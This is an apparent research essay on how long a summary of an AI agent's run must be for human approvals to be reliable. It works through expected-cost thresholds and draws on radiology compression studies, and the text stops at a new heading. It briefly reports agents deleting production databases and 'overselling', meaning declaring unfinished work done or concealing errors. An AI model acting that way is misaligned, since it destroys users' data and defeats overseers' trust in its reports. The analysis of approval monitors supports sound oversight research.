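# How much information an overseer needs to approve an AI agent's action reliably

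## The approval decision and what each mistake costs

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), which picks each action after receiving the result of the previous one. Some actions cause irreversible harm, so many products make the agent stop at certain points and wait for a person's permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 agent systems in real use and finds such approval stops in 15.

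The overseer is the person who approves or refuses the agent's action. The overseer could read the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's run: its instructions, any reasoning the product shows, its actions and their results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) divides a trajectory into steps, each made up of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. Overseers usually read a summary instead, which here means any shortened account of the trajectory, whether written by the agent, written by another model or produced by a program from a template. A shorter summary takes less time to read but has room for fewer facts. Below some length, approvals become unreliable, and that length depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often the agent's actions are dangerous.

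Trajectories get long quickly. In the collection behind *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and the longest run overall reached 200. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a set of 1,170 runs by research agents, 98.5% of runs exceed 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process (about one and a third per English word), and the longest has almost 256,000. Very little of such a record may matter to the person approving. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent changed something outside only twice, when it renamed an account and when it sent a message to the wrong person.

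### Approving a command, a plan or finished work

People use the word "approval" for several different acts. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that browse the web, includes three of them. In the version that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies, the user can edit the agent's plan before work begins, must approve any irreversible action along the way, and checks the final answer.

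A bad plan takes only a few minutes to fix because the work has not happened yet, but the overseer has to judge it before the agent has discovered most of the facts. When the overseer reviews finished work, such as a set of code changes, the facts are known, someone can run tests, and the old version usually still exists. A single command is harder to judge than either. It takes effect as soon as the overseer approves it, it may be only a dozen words long, and its safety can depend on something the agent found hundreds of steps earlier.

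People who carefully review an agent's code or plans don't necessarily review its individual actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, many of whom check an agent's code closely but often approve its actions without a close look. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

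Not every command needs human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at set points that reflect an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to be irreversible. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists data deletion, financial transactions and external communications among the operations that need stricter approval. Software practitioners seem to sort actions in much the same way. In the interviews and survey of *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether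 they could undo it.

### A request to delete a storage bucket

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to free storage in a company's cloud account. The agent works through 600 steps of listing files, checking sizes and comparing dates. The record comes to 150,000 words, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is long but within the range of *IdeaTrail*. The agent then asks to delete a storage bucket, a named container that holds files in the cloud. At step 212, it had printed the bucket's access log, and one line shows that another team's service wrote to the bucket yesterday. The bucket is therefore in use, and deleting it would break that team's service.

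The overseer sees 400 words. The compression ratio, which is the length of the original divided by the length of what the reader gets, is 150,000 / 400, or 375:1. That ratio describes the summary as a whole, so it is little help in judging whether the summary includes the line from step 212 about the other team's service. A line like that is a decisive fact, meaning a fact in the trajectory that would change the right decision if the overseer knew it. A summary that omits it can be accurate about the bucket's size, its age and the money that deletion would save, and still lead a careful reader to the wrong decision.

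Real cases have looked much like this. In February 2026, a coding agent was migrating infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, an online data community, when it ran "terraform destroy", a command that tears down the cloud resources recorded in a file. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts that the agent deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The command is routine in infrastructure work, but it was dangerous here because the file was out of date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that agents sometimes take dangerous actions because of a similar mistake, in which they assume a shared resource is only for testing. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a delete command for the copies on the remote server, though the user may have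 meant only the local ones.

The text of the command therefore gives the overseer too little information, and the whole trajectory gives too much. AWS warns that review is a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action, and that reviewers should not have to search through raw logs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers four principles for the approval screen. It should restate what the user asked for, tie the approval to the exact action, work out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and make claims that can be checked. For the bucket, working out the effect would mean naming the team that loses its data. These principles don't set a length, which is hard to choose because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, a list of steps detailed enough to reveal an error overwhelms the reader, while a high-level summary can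 hide the error.

### Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

A wrongful approval lets through an action that should have been refused, such as the bucket deletion. If nobody had touched the bucket for two years and nobody needed the files, the deletion should have been approved, and blocking it would have been a wrongful refusal.

How often each mistake occurs depends on three proportions. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the overseer refuses, which doctors call sensitivity when describing a test for disease. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer refuses. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, and it depends on the agent and the work, not on the overseer.

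Anthropic publishes figures of this sort for auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which an AI classifier takes the overseer's place. The classifier stopped 83% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and its false-alarm rate on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees was 0.4%. Base rates are harder to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, where an agent declares unfinished work done or conceals an error, in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset of coding work. Overselling is a different fault from a dangerous deletion, and each session can contain many actions, so this figure gives an order of magnitude at best. The rate per action is probably well below 1.8%.

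The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. After a wrongful refusal, the storage stays full for a while and someone has to tell the agent what it may do instead. The harm from a wrongful approval depends heavily on whether the data can be recovered. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes three production databases that agents deleted in 2025 and 2026. In all three cases, the data was recovered through a backup or rollback that the agent could not reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of the reports that state whether the owner recovered the data, 40% describe a loss that was at least partly permanent. That figure is probably too high for mistaken deletions in general, because people seldom write up a mistake that they reversed in a minute.

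The ratio between the two costs is a matter of judgement. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns a cost of 50 when a guard program lets a catastrophic action run, 5 when it misses an action that only needed a person's approval, and 1 when it interrupts a person over a safe action. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI models as supervisors of other agents, gives no numbers but tells the supervisor that breaking a run that was going to succeed and letting an agent make a mistake both count against it. For the bucket, let a wrongful approval cost 100 and a wrongful refusal cost 1.

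### When to refuse

Say the overseer has read the summary and puts the chance that the deletion is dangerous at q. Approving has an expected cost of 100 × q, since the 100 falls due only if the action is dangerous. Refusing has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − q), since a refusal is a mistake only if the action is acceptable. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices, which is to take the option with the lowest expected cost. The overseer should therefore refuse when

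100 × q > 1 − q, which is the same as q > 1/101.

That is just under 1%. An overseer who is 98% sure the deletion is safe should still refuse it, or at least find out more. The threshold falls as a wrongful approval becomes more harmful, but it isn't always low. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same expression, 1/(1 + β), for allocating donor kidneys, where a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of β. Its main results use a β of 0.5, which makes a miss the less serious error and sets the threshold at two-thirds.

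Correct decisions can also have costs, and the formula can include them. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that estimates a woman's risk of ovarian cancer. The paper assigns a cost of 95 to a missed cancer and 5 to an unnecessary operation. A cancer that doctors find and treat still has a cost of 15, because some patients die or fall seriously ill anyway. Finding a cancer therefore reduces the cost by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold for intervening is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

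In the storage bucket example, if a refusal takes up the engineer's afternoon even when it was right, the loss of 1 applies to every refusal, and the threshold becomes 1/100 instead of 1/101. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves this form of the rule for an AI system that must either act or pass the case to someone else, and that incurs a loss every time it passes a case on. The difference is negligible when the ratio of losses is 100 to 1, but at 2 to 1 it raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2.

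The length of the summary matters through the overseer's estimate of q, the chance that the action is dangerous, and doesn't change the threshold. An overseer who reads about the other team's service will put that chance far above 1%, while one whose summary lacks that line has little reason to move from their starting estimate. With nothing to read, the best estimate of q is the base rate. If 2% of such requests are dangerous, which is above the threshold of 1/101, an overseer with no summary minimizes expected loss by refusing every request. If 0.1% are dangerous, they minimize it by approving every request.

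### Two summaries at two base rates

Reading also costs something. Let a minute of the overseer's time cost 0.02, so that a wrongful refusal is worth 50 minutes of reading and a wrongful approval about 83 hours. The expected cost of one request is then

base rate × (1 − catch rate) × 100 + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × 1 + minutes × 0.02.

This example compares two summaries of the same run, using invented but plausible figures. The long one takes 5 minutes to read, and overseers who read it have a catch rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The short one takes 1 minute, with a catch rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. At 240 words a minute, the summaries are about 1,200 and 240 words long, which gives compression ratios of 125:1 and 625:1 for the storage run.

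At a base rate of 2%, the long summary costs 0.20 in wrongful approvals (0.02 × 0.10 × 100), about 0.05 in wrongful refusals (0.98 × 0.05) and 0.10 in reading time, for a total of 0.35. The short one costs 0.08 less in reading time but 0.60 in wrongful approvals, for a total of 0.65, so the long summary is much better. At a base rate of 0.1%, the cost of wrongful approvals falls to 0.01 for the long summary and 0.03 for the short one, while the other costs barely change. The short summary is then better, with a total of 0.08 compared with 0.16 for the long one.

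| What the overseer does | Cost per request, 2% dangerous | Cost per request, 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Refuses everything unread | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reads the short summary (1 minute) | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Reads the long summary (5 minutes) | 0.35 | 0.16 |

In the right-hand column, where danger is rare, the long summary costs more than approving every request unread. Even a perfect summary of that length could only break even, because approving unread costs 0.10 per request at that base rate, and five minutes of reading costs the same before counting any mistakes. The same reasoning rules out the full trajectory. At 240 words a minute, its 150,000 words take more than ten hours to read, which costs 12.5, while refusing outright never costs more than 1.

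The short summary is the better choice up to a base rate of about 0.5%, or one dangerous request in 200, and the long summary is better above that. Below roughly 0.07%, even one minute of reading isn't worthwhile, and it is best to approve unread. Above about 7.8%, it is best to refuse unread, because even readers of the long summary approve too many dangerous requests. Medicine has had a similar model for decades. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) describes it. When a test has costs of its own, a doctor should order it only at middling probabilities of disease, leave the patient untreated below them, and treat without testing above them. The paper also notes that doctors routinely depart from the model, partly because they anticipate regret. Overseers may well do the same.

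Measured error rates can produce the same reversal. Anthropic reports that the first stage of the auto mode classifier, a fast filter, misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions and blocks 8.5% of acceptable ones when used alone. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter flags lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, ignoring computing time. The fast filter alone then has the lower expected loss when 2% of actions are dangerous (0.22 against 0.34), and the full pipeline does when 0.1% are (0.02 against 0.09). The two are equal near 0.8%, but this is a rough estimate because the miss rates come from only 52 actions. A block in auto mode also tends to lead to one retry by the agent, which is less disruptive than a refusal that holds up a person's work.

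### What moves the answer

The formula multiplies the base rate by the cost of a wrongful approval, so a rare danger can still justify a long summary if it is bad enough. Suppose the bucket held the only copy of a company's customer records, and wrongly deleting it cost 1,000 instead of 100. At a base rate of 0.1%, the long summary would then cost 0.25 and the short one 0.35, so the five minutes would be worth spending.

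The relevant base rate is the share of dangerous actions among the requests that reach the overseer, and an organisation can change it by changing which requests it sends. Auto mode, for instance, allows file reads and edits inside the project without any check. If a filter automatically approved nine out of ten acceptable actions and sent the rest to the overseer, along with every dangerous one, a base rate of 0.1% would rise to about 1%, above the 0.5% crossing point. The overseer would get about a tenth as many requests and should read more about each.

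The mix of cases in a test set has the same effect on its results. Turan scored a guard program on 125 actions by coding agents and found that the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. Turan attributes this to the penalty of 50 chosen for a catastrophic miss, and notes that a milder ratio would change the result. The mix of cases also favors this policy, because 83 of the 125 actions were labeled as needing a person's approval or an outright block, a base rate of 66% that few real streams of requests can match.

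The formula also treats each request as the only one that day. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests, and found that sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. The simulation assumed this decline and involved no human reviewers, but the assumption is plausible. If it holds, minutes spent on one summary also reduce the reviewer's attention to the next, and the formula's 0.02 a minute is too low.

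So no single summary length is right for every action. Similarly, Wynants and colleagues find that a universal risk threshold in medicine is usually impossible because the consequences of mistakes differ between settings. An organisation can decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake, and it may be able to estimate the base rate roughly from its logs. But nobody can work out the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at each summary length without watching people decide.

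Radiology faced the same question when hospitals began to store and send scans as digital files. Compression saved space and time, but too much could erase a faint mark that would change the diagnosis. Radiologists looked for the limit with reader studies, in which doctors judge the same kind of case from uncompressed and compressed images.

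## How radiologists set limits on image compression

Image compression can be lossless or lossy. Lossless compression stores the image in fewer bits, for example by giving the most common values the shortest codes, and the original can be recovered bit for bit. The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) gives a normal ratio of only 2:1 to 3:1 for this method. Lossy compression makes much smaller files by permanently discarding some of the image data.

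### What lossy compression discards

JPEG, the format of most digital photographs, works in three steps. The software first cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from an even grey to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number for how strongly it features in the block. The software then rounds every coefficient to one of a small set of permitted values, a step called quantization. If those values are multiples of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40, while a coefficient of 4 becomes 0 and its pattern disappears from the block. Finally, the software codes the rounded numbers losslessly. They take little space because there are few different values and many zeros.

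Nearly all the loss happens in the rounding. Fine patterns tend to have small coefficients, and JPEG usually rounds them more coarsely, so fine detail, subtle texture and faint contrast are lost first. JPEG 2000, a later format, replaces the blocks with wavelets, which are patterns of many sizes that together cover the whole image, but it loses much the same things. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* (Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi, 2020) describes the result in both formats as blurring and distortion at high compression. This rarely matters in a holiday photograph, but it can matter on a chest scan, where a faint smudge a few pixels wide may be a tumor.

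The European Society of Radiology points out that readers can sometimes do better on a lossy image, because much of what the software removes is noise and the result is smoother. The ratios also sound more drastic than they are, because lossless compression would have shrunk the file anyway. The society estimates that a 10:1 lossy image is only about 2.3 to 3.1 times smaller than the lossless version.

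### Seeing a difference and missing a disease

Radiologists have two standards for acceptable loss. Compression is visually lossless if readers can't tell the compressed image from the original, and diagnostically lossless if they can diagnose equally well from either. Readers can test the visual standard just by comparing images. To test the diagnostic standard, they have to look for disease, and the researchers need to know whether it is there.

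In *Assessment of visually lossless irreversible image compression* (2000), Slone, Foos and colleagues used a workstation that alternated between two magnified versions of the same chest X-ray, which made any change easy to see. Five observers compared 20 X-rays at compression ratios from 8:1 to 128:1. Four of the five began to notice a difference between 8:1 and 16:1. Slone and colleagues concluded that 10:1 was acceptable for a first diagnosis, although the observers had only compared images and had not made any diagnoses.

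The threshold depends on the kind of image. Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sections of the body, called slices, which can be thick or thin. AuntMinnie's *Lossy compression perceptible at even low levels* describes a test on slices a millimeter thick or less, compressed at 8:1, 12:1 and 16:1. Readers could notice the compression even at low ratios.

Flint (2012), in *Determining optimal medical image compression*, asked eight physicians to scroll through 40 medical images, each at 100 levels of JPEG quality, and to stop where the distortion became clinically meaningful. On average they stopped at a quality setting of 23 out of 100, and nobody stopped above 44 on any image. In a second test, ten physicians flipped between a compressed image and a near-perfect one and tried to pick the worse of the two. They couldn't do this reliably at settings of 50 or more, which correspond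 to compression ratios of roughly 15:1 or less, but they did better than chance at settings of 35 and 20. So there was a range in which physicians could detect some damage but many would have accepted it. Flint, who co-founded a company that makes software for sharing medical images, notes that telling disease from normal anatomy is a fundamentally different task, which the study didn't test.

Destounis, Somerville and colleagues (2010), in *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, tested something closer to a decision radiologists make at work. They showed 15 radiologists 100 mammograms in pairs and asked whether each image was good enough to compare with the patient's mammogram the following year. The radiologists accepted 97.67% of the lossless images and the same share of the images compressed 40:1 that were shown beside them. They also did no better than chance at picking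 the less compressed image of a pair. Half of the cases were cancers, but the radiologists didn't have to find them, and Destounis and colleagues say that sufficiency in this sense is not diagnostic accuracy.

The visual standard rests on the assumption that a difference nobody can see shouldn't change a diagnosis. It also requires less testing, because one set of comparisons covers every disease, whereas a diagnostic test covers only the disease that readers were looking for. The European Society of Radiology cautions that researchers have not investigated the assumption well, and that compression which passes a visual test may still impair difficult diagnoses, particularly those that depend on faint contrast, fine detail or texture. Whether a difference is visible also depends on the readers and the viewing conditions. In the mammogram study, for instance, readers could not adjust the contrast,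 which radiologists commonly do to bring out faint structures.

The visual standard can also be too strict. According to the society, there is evidence that readers perform just as well on obviously damaged images, for some kinds of image and some diagnoses. But many radiologists are reluctant to read such images, so in practice compression may be limited to what they are comfortable with, even when more would not reduce their accuracy.

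### Sixty chest scans at six ratios

The closest model for testing summaries is an experiment that measured what radiologists found, rather than what they thought of the images. *Thoracic CT images* (Cosman, Davidson and colleagues, 1994) used 60 CT slices of the chest, 30 for detecting enlarged lymph nodes and 30 for detecting lung nodules, which are small round growths. Both sets included some normal chests.

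Their codec (a compression method and its matching decompression), which was not JPEG, predicted each block of 2 × 2 pixels from its neighbors. It then replaced the prediction error with the nearest match from a code book, a list of typical errors that the team had compiled from scans of other patients. A larger code book gives closer matches but needs longer codes. The original slices used 12 bits per pixel, and the six compressed versions used between about 2.6 and 0.57, for compression ratios of roughly 4.5:1, 5.5:1, 7:1, 9:1, 10:1 and 21:1.

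Three radiologists, one of them an author of the paper, each read the original and five of the six compressed versions of every slice, without labels identifying them. Each radiologist did 360 readings, in three sessions of 120 at least two weeks apart. Each slice appeared twice in a session at different compression levels, and the researchers found no significant benefit to the second reading from the first. The radiologists marked abnormalities on the film with a grease pencil and took as long as they liked, so that the task would resemble their everyday work.

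Cosman and colleagues measured the share of abnormalities that a radiologist marked (the catch rate) and the share of marks that were correct. They could not use a false-alarm rate because a scan has no fixed number of places where a radiologist could wrongly mark a nodule. Approvals can have a false-alarm rate because the overseer can wrongly refuse each acceptable action only once.

The team first compared the originals with the three lightest compression levels, 4.5:1, 5.5:1 and 7:1, and found no significant difference. This comparison used the abnormalities that all three radiologists agreed on. For 12 of the 60 slices, they could not agree on what the original showed. The team then compared the heavier levels with these lighter ones, treating each radiologist's own reading of the original as correct. At 9:1 there was still no significant difference. At 10:1, one radiologist found significantly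 fewer lung nodules than at 4.5:1. At 21:1, two radiologists found significantly fewer lymph nodes than at most of the other levels.

The loss at 21:1 is convincing (p < 0.001). The evidence for placing the limit between 9:1 and 10:1 is much weaker. Cosman and colleagues call 10:1 unacceptable, "although barely", based on one result for one radiologist and one disease (p = 0.031). They made enough comparisons that one such result could easily occur by chance. The evidence for 9:1 is also indirect, because it rests on a match with lightly compressed images that matched the originals. Performance seems to have held up to around 10:1 and had clearly dropped by 21:1. The study tested no level in between.

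Too much compression made the radiologists miss more abnormalities. On average, they caught more than 85% of abnormalities at every level except 21:1, while the share of their marks that were correct stayed above 85% at every level and did not differ significantly between levels. In one published example, a slice with three nodules, two radiologists missed one nodule at 21:1 and one radiologist missed another. If shortening summaries has the same effect, it will mostly add wrongful approvals, which are the more harmful mistake in the storage bucket example.

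Radiologists' readings also varied for reasons unrelated to compression. A radiologist might mark one lesion on the original and on the 5.5:1 and 10:1 versions of a slice, but two lesions on the 4.5:1, 7:1 and 21:1 versions. A researcher who compared only the original with the 4.5:1 version would have wrongly concluded that compression caused the difference.

### Other organs, other ratios

In one study, the appearance of chest CT images compressed at 40:1 was a poor guide to how many of the larger nodules observers would find. Feldman, Judy and colleagues (1996), in *Nodule detection performance in compressed chest CT images*, inserted one artificial nodule, between 3 and 5 mm across, into each of 80 images. Six observers searched for it in the original and compressed versions. They called the compressed images unacceptable for clinical use because of the many artifacts (marks created by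 the compression). Their complaint had some basis, since all six found more nodules in the originals, but they still found a high percentage of the 4 mm and 5 mm nodules in the compressed images.

The opposite can happen at a low ratio, where radiologists may perform worse even though the images look fine. Six radiologists read 150 chest radiographs on film and, eight weeks later, read them again on a screen after 10:1 JPEG compression. Five of the six were more accurate on the originals. Overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists caught slightly more of the abnormal cases after compression (81.5% against 78.9%), but their false-alarm rate on normal cases rose from 5.5% to 10.8%. Compression may not have caused these changes, because the radiologists also switched from film to a screen.

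Mammograms seem to tolerate far more compression. Kovacs, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of lossy data compression in primary interpretation for full-field digital mammography*, gave six experienced readers 194 cases with and without JPEG 2000 compression at 80:1. Cancers less than 1 cm across were present in 42% of the cases, a far higher share than in routine screening. The readers caught 87.9% of the cancers either way. Their false-alarm rate was 28.3% with compression and 27.1% without. The study's main score, which also required readers to mark the right place, was 0.01 lower with compression, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.01. The interval is more useful than a report of no significant difference because it limits how large a loss the study could have missed.

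Radiologists coped with 80:1 compression on mammograms but struggled at 21:1 on chest CT. Part of the reason is that a compression ratio measures how much the file shrinks, not how much the image is damaged. A small breast leaves much of a mammogram as empty background, which compresses to almost nothing. Flint notes that the same JPEG quality setting produces different ratios on different images, and the same ratio does more harm to a crowded image than to a plain one. The damage also depends on the codec. Before their study, Destounis and colleagues tested their own codec on images of a phantom, an object containing known specks, fibers and masses. The images met the US scoring standard at 40:1 but failed at 50:1, well below the ratio Kovacs and colleagues used with JPEG 2000.

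The European Society of Radiology therefore considers the compression ratio a poor measure of image quality. It prefers even a crude average of the pixel differences between the original and compressed images, with a separate score for each region that matters to the diagnosis. An image can score well as a whole even if compression has ruined the region containing the tumor. The bucket summary's compression ratio was uninformative for the same reason.

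### National limits

Some radiologists' organizations used this evidence to recommend maximum compression ratios. The table shows part of the comparison that the European Society of Radiology published in 2011. Canada set separate limits for the two main formats.

| Type of image | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | 10:1 | 30:1 | 30:1 | 10:1 |
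| Skeletal radiograph | 10:1 | 30:1 | 20:1 | 10:1 |
| Mammogram | 20:1 | 25:1 | 25:1 | 15:1 |
| CT of the head | 5:1 | 12:1 | 8:1 | 5:1 |
| CT of the chest or skeleton | 5:1 | 15:1 | 15:1 | 8:1 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 5:1 | 24:1 | 24:1 | 7:1 |

Within each country, the limit depends on the body part and the type of scan. Head CT has the lowest limit everywhere, though in the UK some other scans have the same limit. The limit also depends on the file format. Canada allows 12:1 for a head scan in JPEG but only 8:1 in JPEG 2000, even though JPEG 2000 is newer.

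The limits differ widely between countries. Canada permits nearly five times as much compression of magnetic resonance images as the UK does, a difference that anatomy can't explain. The society observes that the recommendations rank the types of image in much the same order and that some countries are simply more conservative. It also says that an acceptable loss is hard to settle on, because it depends on the harm that could result, on expectations about the quality of care and on how much money compression saves. The same considerations determine how much harm wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals do, and a reader study can't supply them. The radiologist David Koff, who led the research behind Canada's figures, recommends lossy compression without reservation in AuntMinnie's *Canadian research finds no loss with lossy compression*, where he reports no significant loss of information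 for most cases at the middle levels tested.

The recommendations also allow different uses of lossy compression. In Canada, radiologists may make the first diagnosis from a lossy image. Elsewhere, some hospitals diagnose from the original and compress it only later, for example after six months in the archive. Radiologists in Australia and New Zealand have their own guideline, RANZCR's *The use of Image Compression in Diagnostic Imaging Guidelines*.

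The United States is stricter about mammograms than about any other kind of image. The American College of Radiology tells clinics that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires lossless images for final interpretation and storage. For other scans, according to Kovacs and colleagues, doctors may use their own judgement. The updated mammography rules that the FDA began to enforce in September 2024 still center on the original image. FDA's *Important Information* says that clinics must keep original mammograms for at least five years and must be able to send the original digital images when another clinic needs them for a final interpretation. The strictest rule therefore applies to a kind of image that did well at 80:1 compression, although that result comes from a single study of 194 cases. With so little evidence against it, the rule is defensible if the regulator cares more about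 avoiding missed cancers than about saving storage.

### Software readers

AI programs now read scans too, and compression may affect their accuracy differently than it affects radiologists'. Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, ran a commercial AI program on chest radiographs of 335 patients who had had surgery for lung nodules. The program found 188 of the nodules in the uncompressed images, 184 at 10:1 and 175 at 50:1. Only the results at 50:1 were significantly worse. The false-positive rate also fell, from 13% to 10%, perhaps because compression smoothed away some specks that the program would have mistaken for nodules.

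Kohzai and colleagues consider this comparable to doctors' performance. In the earlier studies they review, doctors reading chest radiographs showed no significant loss at 25:1 but a marked loss at 50:1. In another test, doctors performed adequately at 40:1. But no doctor read these 335 radiographs at the three levels, so the comparison is loose.

The results also show that compression can look harmless when the reader is weak. Some nodules appear only as a faint haze. The program found just 8 of 46 such nodules in the uncompressed images, and 7 at both 10:1 and 50:1 compression. This small drop is weak evidence that compression is harmless, because the program missed most of these nodules even without compression and so had few detections to lose. A test of summaries could mislead in the same way. If overseers miss a decisive fact even when they read a long account, a short summary that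 omits it will seem just as good.

Chen and colleagues compared software with a pathologist on the same three tasks, using microscope images of tissue. For each task, they looked for the compression at which the software's performance began to drop, and asked the pathologist for the highest compression at which the task still felt comfortable. For outlining cell nuclei, both limits were about 33:1, which leaves a file about 3% of its original size. For outlining cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the software's limit was about 25:1 and the pathologist's was 100:1. For finding lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, the software's limit was higher, at about 20:1 compared with 14:1 for the pathologist. The human limits are rough, because each came from one pathologist who looked at ten images per compression level and reported how confident they felt, and the study didn't measure their accuracy.

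Still, the order changed from task to task, so neither kind of reader can substitute for the other. This matters for approvals because an AI model often screens an agent's actions before a person sees them, or instead of a person. A summary length that works for one kind of reader would need a separate test with the other.

### Where summaries differ from images

The method doesn't depend on image files, so it carries over quite well to summaries. Researchers can take agent runs in which they know whether the proposed action was dangerous, have people decide whether to approve the action from summaries of several lengths, and find the length at which decisions get worse. In 2026, *Assessment of emphysema with simulated low-dose dark-field radiography* used the method to test how far doctors could reduce the radiation dose of a new type of lung X-ray. The score was the area under the curve,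 the chance that readers rate a diseased case above a healthy one. It was 0.86 at the full dose, 0.85 at half, 0.84 at 30% and 0.82 at 20%, and only the last differed significantly from the full dose. The decline looks gradual, as it may well be with summaries, so the loss may begin before the point at which a test first detects it.

Radiology also gives good reason to expect that different kinds of action will need separate limits. If a head scan and a mammogram need different compression ratios, a file deletion and a bank transfer probably need different summaries. Asking overseers whether a summary seems sufficient is a poor way to set these limits, because radiologists sometimes rejected compression that didn't reduce their accuracy, and may at other times accept compression that does.

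The radiologists' compression ratios don't carry over to summaries of an agent's work. The summary of the storage run had a ratio of 375:1, far higher than any in the national tables, but that doesn't make it unsafe. A codec has to reproduce the whole image, including the parts no doctor needs, whereas a summary doesn't have to reproduce any of its source. One sentence about the other team's service would be enough for an overseer to make the right decision about the bucket.

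Image codecs and language models that write summaries differ mainly in how they select what to remove. A codec removes detail according to size and contrast, whether or not the detail is part of a tumor, so researchers can predict that small things, faint things and fine textures are at risk. A language model selects by meaning, so the line in the access log may appear in a 20-word summary if the model treats it as important, and may be missing from a 2,000-word summary if it doesn't. Image compression also tends to blur a nodule gradually as the ratio rises, so some readers still find it. A fact in a summary is more often either present or absent, although vague wording ("some recent activity in the bucket") can obscure it too. Size may therefore predict the loss less well for summaries than for images, and two summaries of the same length can differ greatly in how safe they are to rely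 on.

Summaries also have no equivalent of the visual standard. Radiologists could choose a cautious compression ratio by finding the point at which nobody could tell the copy from the original, and hope that every diagnosis was safe below it. That test doesn't work for summaries, because anyone can tell 400 words from 150,000. The remaining test takes more work, because people have to make decisions using the summaries and somebody has to check whether those decisions were right.

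Damage to an image is often visible. The observers in the study by Feldman and colleagues could see the artifacts and objected to them, and a doctor who distrusts an image can ask for the original. A summary that leaves out the access log still reads smoothly, with no visible sign that anything is missing. An overseer may therefore feel confident because the summary is well written, even though it omits a fact they need.

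Summaries can also describe things that never happened. Codecs introduce false detail too, though to a small degree. The European Society of Radiology warns that readers may mistake a compression artifact for disease, and the codec of Cosman and colleagues filled each block with the nearest match from its code book, so an unusual structure could come out looking more typical than it was. Some newer codecs use neural networks to generate plausible texture, which makes them more like summarizers, but the reader studies from Cosman and colleagues to Kohzai and colleagues all used older methods. The artifacts in those studies were at worst smudges that a doctor had to interpret, whereas a language model can falsely state that no other service uses the bucket, which is the question the overseer needs to settle. Even an overseer who had planned to check the log might then approve the deletion without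 doing so.

A codec with fixed settings compresses an image the same way every time, so a hospital can rely on an old study as long as it keeps the software and settings that the study used. But the society warns that compressing an image to 10:1 with one method and later to 20:1 with another can give a far worse result than going straight to 20:1. The model that writes an agent's summaries may change every few months, and new instructions can change what a summary leaves out without changing its length. Something like double compression also happens when an agent condenses its own history partway through a long run and then writes the overseer's summary from the condensed version. A limit measured with one model and one set of instructions is evidence about that combination, and it becomes weaker evidence with each update.

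JPEG 2000 lets a doctor on a slow connection open a rough version of a scan and then fetch the full detail for one region, up to the lossless original. The rough version shows the whole chest, so the doctor can see a suspicious shadow and know where to look more closely. A summary could similarly link each sentence to the steps behind it, but the overseer of the storage run would have to decide to open step 212 without any sign in the summary that it was worth opening.

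## The least information a decision needs, in theory

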